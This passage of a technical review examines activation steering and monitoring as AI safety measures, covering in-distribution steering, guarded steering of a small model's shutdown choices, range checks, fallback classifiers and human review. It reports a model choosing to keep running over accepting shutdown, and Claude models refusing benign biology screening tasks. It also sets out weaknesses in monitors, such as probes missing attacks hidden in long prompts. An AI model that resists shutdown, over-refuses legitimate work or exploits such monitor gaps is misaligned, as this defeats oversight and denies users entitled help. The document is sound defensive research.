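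Meek and colleagues ran a second test on everyday writing tasks that also invite cheating. The activations had a different distribution on these tasks, so they set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new thresholds and strengths. The difference-of-means direction from the coding tasks still cut hacks from 42% to 28%, but at a shift of −24, whereas −6 had been enough to eliminate hacking in code. A developer who reused the coding settings would probably have seen little effect and might have concluded that the direction didn't transfer.

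### In-Distribution Steering

While capping limits an activation along one direction, In-Distribution Steering, the method of Vogels and colleagues, limits it across its leading principal components. The method takes the largest step along the steering vector that keeps the result within the distance containing 95% of the target examples.

Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the target examples in the space of those components, let h and v be the activation and the steering vector in the same space, and let ε be the 95th-percentile distance. The method looks for the largest α that satisfies

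(h + αv − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h + αv − μ) ≤ ε²

Multiplying out gives a quadratic condition, Aα² + Bα + C ≤ 0, with

- A = vᵀΣ⁻¹v
- B = 2vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)
- C = D² − ε², where D is the activation's Mahalanobis distance from the target mean before steering

A is positive, so the quadratic is a parabola that opens upwards, and the condition holds between its two roots. The largest permitted step is the upper root:

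α = (−B + √(B² − 4AC)) / 2A

In the numerical example, v is −4, the target mean is 0 and the target standard deviation is 2. For the activation at 10, A is 4, B is −20 and C is about 21.2, so the roots are 1.52 and 3.48. A step of 1.52 would move the activation to 3.9, just inside the target range. The method takes the larger step, 3.48, which moves the activation across the range to −3.9, near the opposite end.

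Vogels and colleagues chose the largest step because they wanted the strongest steering that keeps the text coherent. As a result, with a single coordinate, every activation ends at −3.9, even a harmless −1. The formula doesn't check for harm, so a developer who wants to leave ordinary text unchanged would have to add that check. The method would become a cap at the near edge of the target range if it used the lower root instead and made no change when that root is negative.

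If B² − 4AC is negative, the line along the steering vector misses the target region, so no step can satisfy the condition. The method still acts, using α = −B/2A, the bottom of the parabola, to bring the activation as close to the target mean as that line allows.

Suppose the example has a second coordinate, uncorrelated with the first, with a target mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared cut-off for two Gaussian coordinates is 5.99. An activation at (10, 3) has a squared distance of 34. The steering vector changes only the first coordinate, so it can't reduce the squared distance below the 9 that the second contributes. The method moves the activation to (0, 3), which is much closer but still out of range.

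This avoids the jumps that affect transport support, because the two roots merge smoothly as an activation moves out of reach. It also shortens the step for activations that are unusual in a sideways direction. For example, (10, 0) moves 14.9 units along the first coordinate, while (10, 3) moves 10. But when no in-range result exists, the name "In-Distribution" no longer describes what the method does. The sign of B² − 4AC shows, without extra computation, when the end requirement has failed, and a cautious system could use it to abstain or call on another safeguard.

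Two details weaken the guarantee even when a solution exists. Vogels and colleagues keep only enough components to explain 40% of the variance, so the condition doesn't apply to the rest of the activation. They also fit the target distribution on the last token of each prompt but steer at every token of the answer, where activations may be distributed differently.

### How In-Distribution Steering compares with other methods

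Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters. Their score is the share of answers lacking the target behaviour that gained it after steering. If steering made the behaviour less common overall, the score is negative and gives the share of answers with the behaviour that lost it. The table shows averages over the six models for open-ended text, with the perplexity of the steered text after the slash.

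| Behaviour to induce | In-Distribution Steering | MERA | Fixed strength of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible invention of facts | 0.25 / 4.5 | 0.27 / 4.8 | 0.06 / 4.2 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 0.52 / 3.9 | 0.49 / 3.7 | 0.05 / 3.6 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.86 / 5.8 | −0.22 / 14.5 | 0.84 / 5.1 |

In-Distribution Steering was the only one of the three methods that did well on both of the last two behaviours. A fixed strength of 1 was about right for compliance but far too weak for the other behaviours, which is the problem an adaptive step is meant to solve. MERA matched In-Distribution Steering on the first two behaviours but failed on the third, where its text often collapsed. On Gemma 2 2B, MERA's average step for the third behaviour was more than twice as long as In-Distribution Steering's.

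The comparison with MERA is not quite fair, because Vogels and colleagues reimplemented it with a difference-of-means vector in place of its error probe and tuned its threshold only on a spam-detection dataset. The original method sets a threshold for each task and abstains if no threshold helps enough. The gap between In-Distribution Steering and MERA was much smaller on seven datasets where the model answers with a single token, which are closer to MERA's intended use. The average scores there were 0.38 for In-Distribution Steering, 0.32 for MERA and 0.15 for a fixed strength of 1.

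All three open-ended tests also steer models towards behaviour that a safety measure would try to reduce. In the "refusal" task, for example, the model scores a point for accepting a harmful request. The geometry works the same way in either direction, but a safety application would use ordinary well-behaved text as its target examples. Such text is usually more varied, which widens the target range and permits longer steps.

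The results don't separate activations by how far they started from the calibration data, so they can't show how well the method works on those furthest away. They do suggest that the 95% limit makes steering slightly less effective, since looser limits worked slightly better on Gemma 2 2B.

### Keeping the smallest step that passes a test

Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, takes nearly the opposite approach, using the smallest step that works and judging success by the model's output. The model reads a scenario in which someone is about to shut down a program, and picks between an answer that accepts the shutdown and one that keeps the program running. A classifier first decides whether the scenario involves a shutdown. If it does, and the model prefers to keep running, the method tries five steering strengths, from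 1% to 20% of the activation's length. It keeps the first that passes three tests:

1. The model's preferred answer changes to accepting the shutdown.
2. The probability of the other answer falls.
3. The two valid answers together keep a probability of at least 0.5 and lose no more than 0.02 of it.

The third test guards against a switch that happens only because steering has pushed the model towards nonsense. If no steering strength passes, the original output is kept.

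The method rarely found an acceptable step. Davaripour presented each scenario with the answers in both orders. Among the cases where the classifier detected a shutdown and the model chose to keep running, steering changed the model's choice in 2 of 39 in validation and 2 of 84 in a held-out set of unfamiliar scenario types. In all four, the model already accepted the shutdown when the answers came in the other order, so the method changed only choices that were already close. It changed none of the 272 decisions in the control scenarios, even though the classifier wrongly flagged some of those scenarios.

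So few successes, on such a tiny model, are weak evidence of the method's value. A random direction with five attempts might also have changed a few close choices, so it is unclear how much the fitted direction contributed. The design is still useful outside the calibration range because its acceptance test checks what the steered model would do with the particular input, and doesn't assume that the activation resembles the fitting data. If a correction fails on an unfamiliar activation, the test rejects it.

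The test takes little compute here because the answer is one token. For open-ended text, a system would have to generate part of an answer at each strength and use a scorer to rate it, and the scorer would have its own calibration range.

### A normal reading need not mean normal behaviour

Caps and In-Distribution Steering both assume that an activation with normal measurements will lead to normal text. There are several reasons to doubt this.

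A cap corrects only part of an activation, so it can break correlations just as transport support can. Suppose two coordinates both have a target mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, with a correlation of 0.9, and an activation has a value of 10 on each. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the target examples is 26. Capping the first coordinate at 3.3 and leaving the second at 10 raises the squared distance to 68.

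*ContextEcho* includes a small direct test. After part of a long coding session, Qwen 3 32B gave less assistant-like answers to personal questions, and its projection onto the Assistant Axis had fallen. Adding a vector at layer 32 brought the projection back towards its level in a fresh conversation, but the answers did not recover. Their average score fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3. The test used only four steering strengths, so that decline could easily be chance, but the lack of any recovery is more informative. Steering at a single layer may partly explain why the answers didn't recover, since Lu and colleagues also found that capping one layer did little. The result doesn't contradict their finding that capping reduces harmful answers, because the drift here was in tone and self-description. It does show that a developer can't use the projection to confirm that a correction worked,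 because the correction changes the projection directly.

Matching the whole distribution doesn't help if no activations lie near its centre. If the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a loop, the centre of the loop is at distance zero from the mean, even though no day produces an activation there. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steered a model between such concepts, using questions like "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along a curve fitted to the activations produced outputs much closer to the model's natural ones than steering in a straight line did.

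*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) offers a more general version of this repair. It trains a diffusion model on natural activations to remove noise from them. It then uses this model to clean up steered activations as if they were slightly noisy, aiming to restore fluency while keeping the steered meaning. The risk in a safety setting is that the nearest natural activation might be the harmful one that steering moved away from.

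Even a perfect repair wouldn't produce a state the model could have reached by itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. Prompts are countable, so the activations they produce are a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shift by a fixed vector has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem applies equally to a shift of a billionth of a unit, which would have no noticeable effect. The theorem shows that an activation inside the target range isn't necessarily a state the model naturally enters, but it leaves open how much the difference matters.

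*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless unnatural activations, which differ from natural ones only in ways that don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which trigger computations that natural inputs never trigger.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can distinguish genuine interventions from those that succeed through a hidden pathway. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, built so that no ordinary test prompt would activate them, and then made 1.4 million interventions on two simple grammar tasks. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. For the pronoun task, the distance from an edited activation to its nearest natural neighbours was larger for interventions that used a hidden pathway than for genuine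 ones only 21% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. Chance is 50%, so the interventions that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations. Mahalanobis distance did well in some models and worse than chance in others.

Testing later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each neuron in those layers back into the range it shows when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This separated the two kinds of success 82% to 100% of the time when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was abnormal, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. A refinement that also accounts for combinations helped in some of those cases and failed in others.

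The pathways were artificial, and natural ones may be uncommon. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed this kind of dependence. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the intervention from using the genuine direction. A developer who steers for safety also cares more about the answer than the mechanism, provided the answer stays good on new inputs. Nobody has checked that it does outside the calibration range, and there is less reason to expect it when the correction works through an unnatural pathway. A range check on the corrected activation is therefore useful for rejecting bad corrections, but someone still needs to score the text when a correction passes.

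## Choosing between acting, abstaining and a fallback

When a harm check flags an activation that also fails the range check, the system has to respond before anyone can score the text that would follow. There are reasonable arguments for both acting and abstaining, but both have weak premises.

### The argument for acting

The argument for acting rests on the claim that harm is more likely among out-of-range activations than among familiar ones. The distance tests described earlier mostly support this claim, but harm can still be far too rare among out-of-range activations to justify correcting one just because it is out of range.

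The next premise is that abstaining does not prevent the harm. This is true unless the unmodified model would have refused anyway, and a reliable flag from the harm check makes that refusal less likely.

The argument's weakest premise is that an imperfect correction lowers expected harm. Some vectors had no visible effect on new kinds of question, and some of the corrections that Goyal and Daumé tested made jailbreaks more successful. A correction whose effect is unknown therefore can't be assumed to have even a small benefit.

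### The argument for abstaining

Nobody has measured what the correction does to activations outside its calibration range. Usually nobody has measured what the unmodified model does with those activations either, even if its developers tested it broadly, so abstaining may not be the more cautious choice. The lack of data is a reason to test the correction there, but it doesn't show that the correction fails.

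There is good evidence that a correction can make matters worse, but whether to apply one also depends on how much worse. An unhelpful answer does far less damage than working instructions for an attack, so a correction that often spoils answers can be worth applying if harm is likely enough without it.

The model's other safeguards, such as its trained refusals and any classifier that screens its output, support abstaining only if they succeed where the correction is in doubt. Similar safeguards tend to fail together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared jailbreak detectors for Anthropic's Claude models. On a set of real attempts, the scores of two language-model classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a classifier and an activation probe, although all of them learned from similar data. A developer who relies on another safeguard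 when abstaining should check that it works differently from the correction and that it actually receives the case.

### Handing the case over

Under the third position, the intervention explicitly hands any case that fails the range check to a fallback safeguard that doesn't depend on the same calibration data. Similarly, drug regulators ask for further evidence when an impurity falls outside a prediction model's domain.

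But the fallback also has a calibration range, and the case may fall outside it. Its drawbacks also mainly affect people whose inputs are unusual. If the model had refused whenever the monitor that reacted to harmless Swahili raised a flag, the model would have been almost useless in that language.

Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1950s, in classifiers that may decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to decline. Ambiguity rejection is for cases where the classifier can't reliably pick the right answer, and novelty rejection is for cases unlike its training data. A harm score close to its threshold calls for ambiguity rejection, while a range check is a form of novelty rejection. A simple method of novelty rejection is to decline any case unusually far from the classifier's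 decision boundary. That would catch the activation at 10 in the numerical example, but it would miss an activation that was unusual in some other direction.

A classifier that declines leaves the decision to someone else, whereas a steering system that abstains still produces the unsteered answer. Rejection in this research therefore corresponds to the fallback rather than to abstaining, so its good results don't support leaving an activation unchanged.

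How much a system gains by abstaining depends on how well it ranks cases by how likely it is to get them right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one. If a classifier is right on 80% of cases, a perfect ranking would let it answer exactly those and abstain on the rest. Real classifiers fall short partly because their confidence scores are higher for some wrong answers than for some right ones. Rescaling the scores does little to fix this, because it rarely changes their order. Similarly, converting a range check's Mahalanobis distance to leverage or a percentile doesn't change which activations it rejects first. If the check rejects harmless Swahili before harmful English, the developer needs a better measure or more varied data.

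*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard rule in research on learning to defer, which is that a system defers when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case. Doubts about a correction therefore justify a fallback only if the fallback would do better, after allowing for its drawbacks.

### Expected costs

Let q be the chance of harm if the system does nothing, and H the loss from that harm. Acting prevents the harm with probability s. It also does damage with probability r, and the loss from that damage is D. A fallback adds a loss of c each time the system uses it and misses a share m of the harm.

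For example, suppose D = 1, so one spoiled answer is the unit of loss, and H = 100, s = 0.3, r = 0.4, c = 0.5 and m = 0.1.

| Response | Expected cost | At q = 0.02 | At q = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | qH | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Act | q(1 − s)H + rD | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| Fallback | c + qmH | 0.7 | 0.52 |

Acting beats abstaining when qsH is greater than rD, which here means q is above 1.3%. The fallback beats abstaining when q is above 0.56%. Acting beats the fallback only when q is below 0.17%, where abstaining beats both, so with these numbers acting is never the best choice.

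Acting can be the best choice with other numbers. At q = 0.02, a well-tested correction with s = 0.8 and r = 0.1 would have an expected loss of 0.5, less than the fallback's. Acting with the original s and r also wins at this q if the fallback's expected loss is above 1.6 per case, as it might be for careful human review. If there is no fallback, acting is the better choice once harm is reasonably likely, because H is much larger than D. Even a correction that spoiled every answer would beat abstaining if q were above 0.033.

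D needs to be estimated carefully, because a correction can do worse damage than spoiling an answer. Suppose that in 1% of damaged cases, the correction weakens a refusal and lets through a harm with a loss of 100. The average D is then about 2, and acting at q = 0.02 has an expected loss of 2.2, which is worse than doing nothing.

q depends on the information the system already has about the case. In an earlier example, a range check flagged about 10,050 conversations in a million, of which 50 were harmful. That makes q about 0.5%, which gives an expected loss of 0.50 for abstaining, 0.55 for the fallback and 0.75 for acting. Being out of range therefore doesn't quite justify even the fallback.

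An added harm check might flag half of those 50 harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones. Among the 525 or so conversations that both checks flag, q is 4.8%, and the expected loss is 1.0 for the fallback, 3.7 for acting and 4.8 for abstaining. Among the rest, q is 0.26% and abstaining has the lowest expected loss. These results support using the fallback when both checks flag an activation and leaving the activation alone when only the range check does.

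The rule fails if the harm check misses unfamiliar attacks, because the unflagged conversations would include all the harmful ones. It also fails if people learn that unfamiliar inputs get less scrutiny. If attackers raised the number of harmful out-of-range conversations from 50 to 500, q would be 4.8% before any harm check, and the fallback would be worth using on every out-of-range conversation.

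### When s and r are unknown

This calculation is hard to apply outside the calibration range because s and r are unknown there. A developer can measure both on familiar activations, but the choice is easy in those cases.

A fallback removes much of the need to estimate s and r. Choosing between the fallback and abstaining requires neither, and a rough bound on s may be enough to choose between the fallback and acting. At q = 0.02, acting beats the fallback only if s is greater than 0.65 + r/2, so a developer who doubts that the correction would prevent 65% of unfamiliar harm can choose the fallback over acting without estimating r.

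The fallback's miss rate is also uncertain on unfamiliar cases, but in the illustration it could rise from 10% to 65% before the fallback became no better than acting. The most important unknown is q, which the developer can estimate only by labelling a sample of out-of-range conversations from actual use.

Without a fallback, the choice between acting and abstaining again depends on s and r. The loss formula is linear in both, so someone who thinks s is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6 should choose as if it were 0.3, but those probabilities need some evidence.

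### Holding back the most extreme examples

A developer can get some of that evidence by treating part of the calibration set as if it were out of range:

1. Measure each example's distance from the centre of the calibration set, and hold back the most distant tenth or fifth. Include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, since most of the damage in use will be to harmless answers.
2. Fit the steering vector, thresholds and range check again on the remaining examples.
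3. Generate answers to the held-back prompts with and without the correction. Do the same for a random sample of familiar prompts that played no part in the fitting.
4. Score every answer for harm and for quality, without telling the scorer which answers were steered.
5. Sort the prompts into bands by distance, and report s and r for each band.

If 40% of the unsteered answers in a band are harmful and 28% of the steered ones are, steering has cut harmful answers by 30%, so s is 0.3. r is the share of answers that steering made worse. Any new harms that steering caused should appear separately, because averaging them into s would hide them and they are far worse than a spoiled answer.

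The test needs about 245 answers of each kind in every band to detect a fall from 40% to 28% with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. Holding back a fifth of 500 examples provides only 100 prompts for the test, so the developer would have to write more prompts or settle for a single wide band.

This test also covers only a limited distance. In the numerical example, holding back the top tenth of the source examples and refitting lowers the mean from 4 to about 3.8 and the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.84. The highest held-back example, at 7, is then 3.8 standard deviations above the new mean, while the activation at 10 is six standard deviations above the mean of the full set. A steady fall in s from band to band would be a good reason not to act at 10. If s did not fall, the developer would still be extrapolating, but from better evidence than before.

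The test doesn't measure what happens with new kinds of input. A very intense toxic sentence and a polite Swahili one can lie at the same distance from the calibration data, but only the first resembles the held-back extremes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives an idea of how much a new kind of input can matter. It trained activation probes on 18 datasets of harmless prompts and attacks. Their ranking score (AUC) was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary cross-validation, which tests on new prompts from the same datasets, than when each dataset in turn was held out for testing. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so the probes could have learned the quirks of each source.

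Developers should therefore also hold out whole languages, formats and types of attack for testing. This is closer to real use, but it still covers only the kinds of input that somebody thought to collect.

### Fallbacks for a language model

Refusal adds no delay, but it can turn away people with harmless requests, and how often this happens varies greatly between models. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude models had to screen biological sequences for hazards, and some refused to do the task. Claude Opus 4.8 refused for 76.4% of toxins and 6.6% of benign sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused for 82.8% and 37.6%. Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many benign sequences, and its higher refusal rate on toxins could be due to chance. Refusing whenever a range check fails would probably be even worse, because an activation's distance from the calibration range is a weaker sign of harm than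 the content of a request.

A slower classifier is a better first fallback than refusal, since a false alarm leads to a second check. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a linear probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange and escalates suspicious exchanges to a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. They ran it on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025, without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so about 99 in 100 escalated exchanges would have gone ahead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the previous system. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the new system.

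That probe escalates cases because of their harm scores. A range check would add a second reason to escalate, and some evidence suggests that systems need one. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the probe's answer when its score was very high or very low and consulting Flash in between. Consulting Flash on 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. But an out-of-range activation can have an extreme score, in which case this rule never consults Flash. That could let through attacks hidden in very long prompts, since the simple linear probe missed nearly all of them, while Flash missed only 6.06%.

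Delay depends on how many cases the system escalates. In a staged toxicity filter from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), widening the band of uncertain scores sent most samples to the last stage and raised the delay from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds. Classifiers that reason at length take longer. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's Safety Reasoner receives only cases that faster classifiers select, and OpenAI sometimes runs it asynchronously, without holding back the answer. This removes the delay, but a harmful answer may reach the user before the reasoner finishes.

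Human review is a weak fallback when people have to make the same decision many times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, a coding agent that asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, so careful owners of real projects may do better. The decline over a session is still a good reason to send people few cases.

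Experts can also become less accurate as they tire. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their method uses an expert's recent record to decide whether to defer, and with simulated experts it was more accurate than deferral that didn't account for time. A language model's operator could do something similar by adding cases with known answers to the review queue and tracking reviewers' accuracy on them.

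Capacity is the other limit on human review. At five minutes each, the 10,050 conversations that failed the range check in the earlier example would occupy about 105 people for an eight-hour day, and the 525 that both checks flagged would occupy six. When cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, the backlog grows. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a simulation in which three approvers could keep up with 200 participants who submitted drafts at a low rate, but not with 500.

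When the model is an agent, the system can block a single action and let the work continue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and a slower second stage that rechecked them, reducing false alarms to 0.4%. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person. The second stage also let through more actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In a small set of 52 such actions, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the fast filter alone. So a fallback that rarely interrupts harmless work may have a miss rate well above the 10% in the illustration.

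The delay can be short. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) measured a median of 67.6 milliseconds for a different check that runs before every action. Blocking actions also suits unfamiliar activations, because the system can let the agent keep reading and planning, and intervene only when it tries to delete, send or publish something. This doesn't help when the text itself is harmful.

### Shifting gradually as distance grows

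A range check with a single cut-off treats an activation just inside the boundary very differently from one just outside. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, replace the cut-off with a gradual shift from a model's own prediction to a fallback prediction:

p(y|x) = T · p_f(y|x) + (1 − T) · p₀(y|x), with T = sigmoid(−g(D))

Here p_f is the model's prediction, p₀ is the fallback and D is the Mahalanobis distance between the input and the training data. The function g is a small neural network whose output never falls as D rises, so T, the weight on the model's prediction, shrinks towards zero with distance. Unless the user supplies a better fallback, the one for numerical predictions is a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the model's predictions on its training data. This represents knowing little about the particular input.

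On corrupted face photographs, TrustMix reduced the median penalty for confident errors (the negative log-likelihood) from 8.36 to 1.57. A simpler method that only increased the model's predicted uncertainty with distance reduced it to 2.12. The two methods performed almost equally at predicting review scores on unfamiliar websites. Distance predicted the model's errors in every task, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.49, so in some tasks distance was barely informative.

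Ziomek and colleagues fit g using only familiar data. This works because familiar cases also vary in distance. Removing the most distant of them before fitting usually hurt performance on unfamiliar data much more than removing the same number at random. A developer who runs the held-back test should therefore put the extreme examples back before fitting the final system.

Applying the same idea to steering requires choosing what to shift towards. Multiplying the correction by T would remove the jumps at the edge of a fitted range, but it would make the unmodified model the fallback. The intervention would gradually abstain as D grows, so it would correct the most extreme activations least. With g(D) = D − 4, for example, the activation at 10, where D is 6, would receive 12% of the correction, so a shift of −4 would move it only to 9.5.

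A system can blend harm scores much as TrustMix blends two predictions, although it cannot blend an answer with a refusal. For escalated exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues combine the scores of the probe and the classifier with fixed weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A developer could instead reduce the probe's weight as distance from the calibration range grows, so that the decision on a very unfamiliar activation depends almost entirely on the classifier. Whether this helps would depend on how good the classifier is on those cases. Ziomek and colleagues describe the same problem as the main limitation of their method, since moving towards a badly chosen fallback can make predictions worse.
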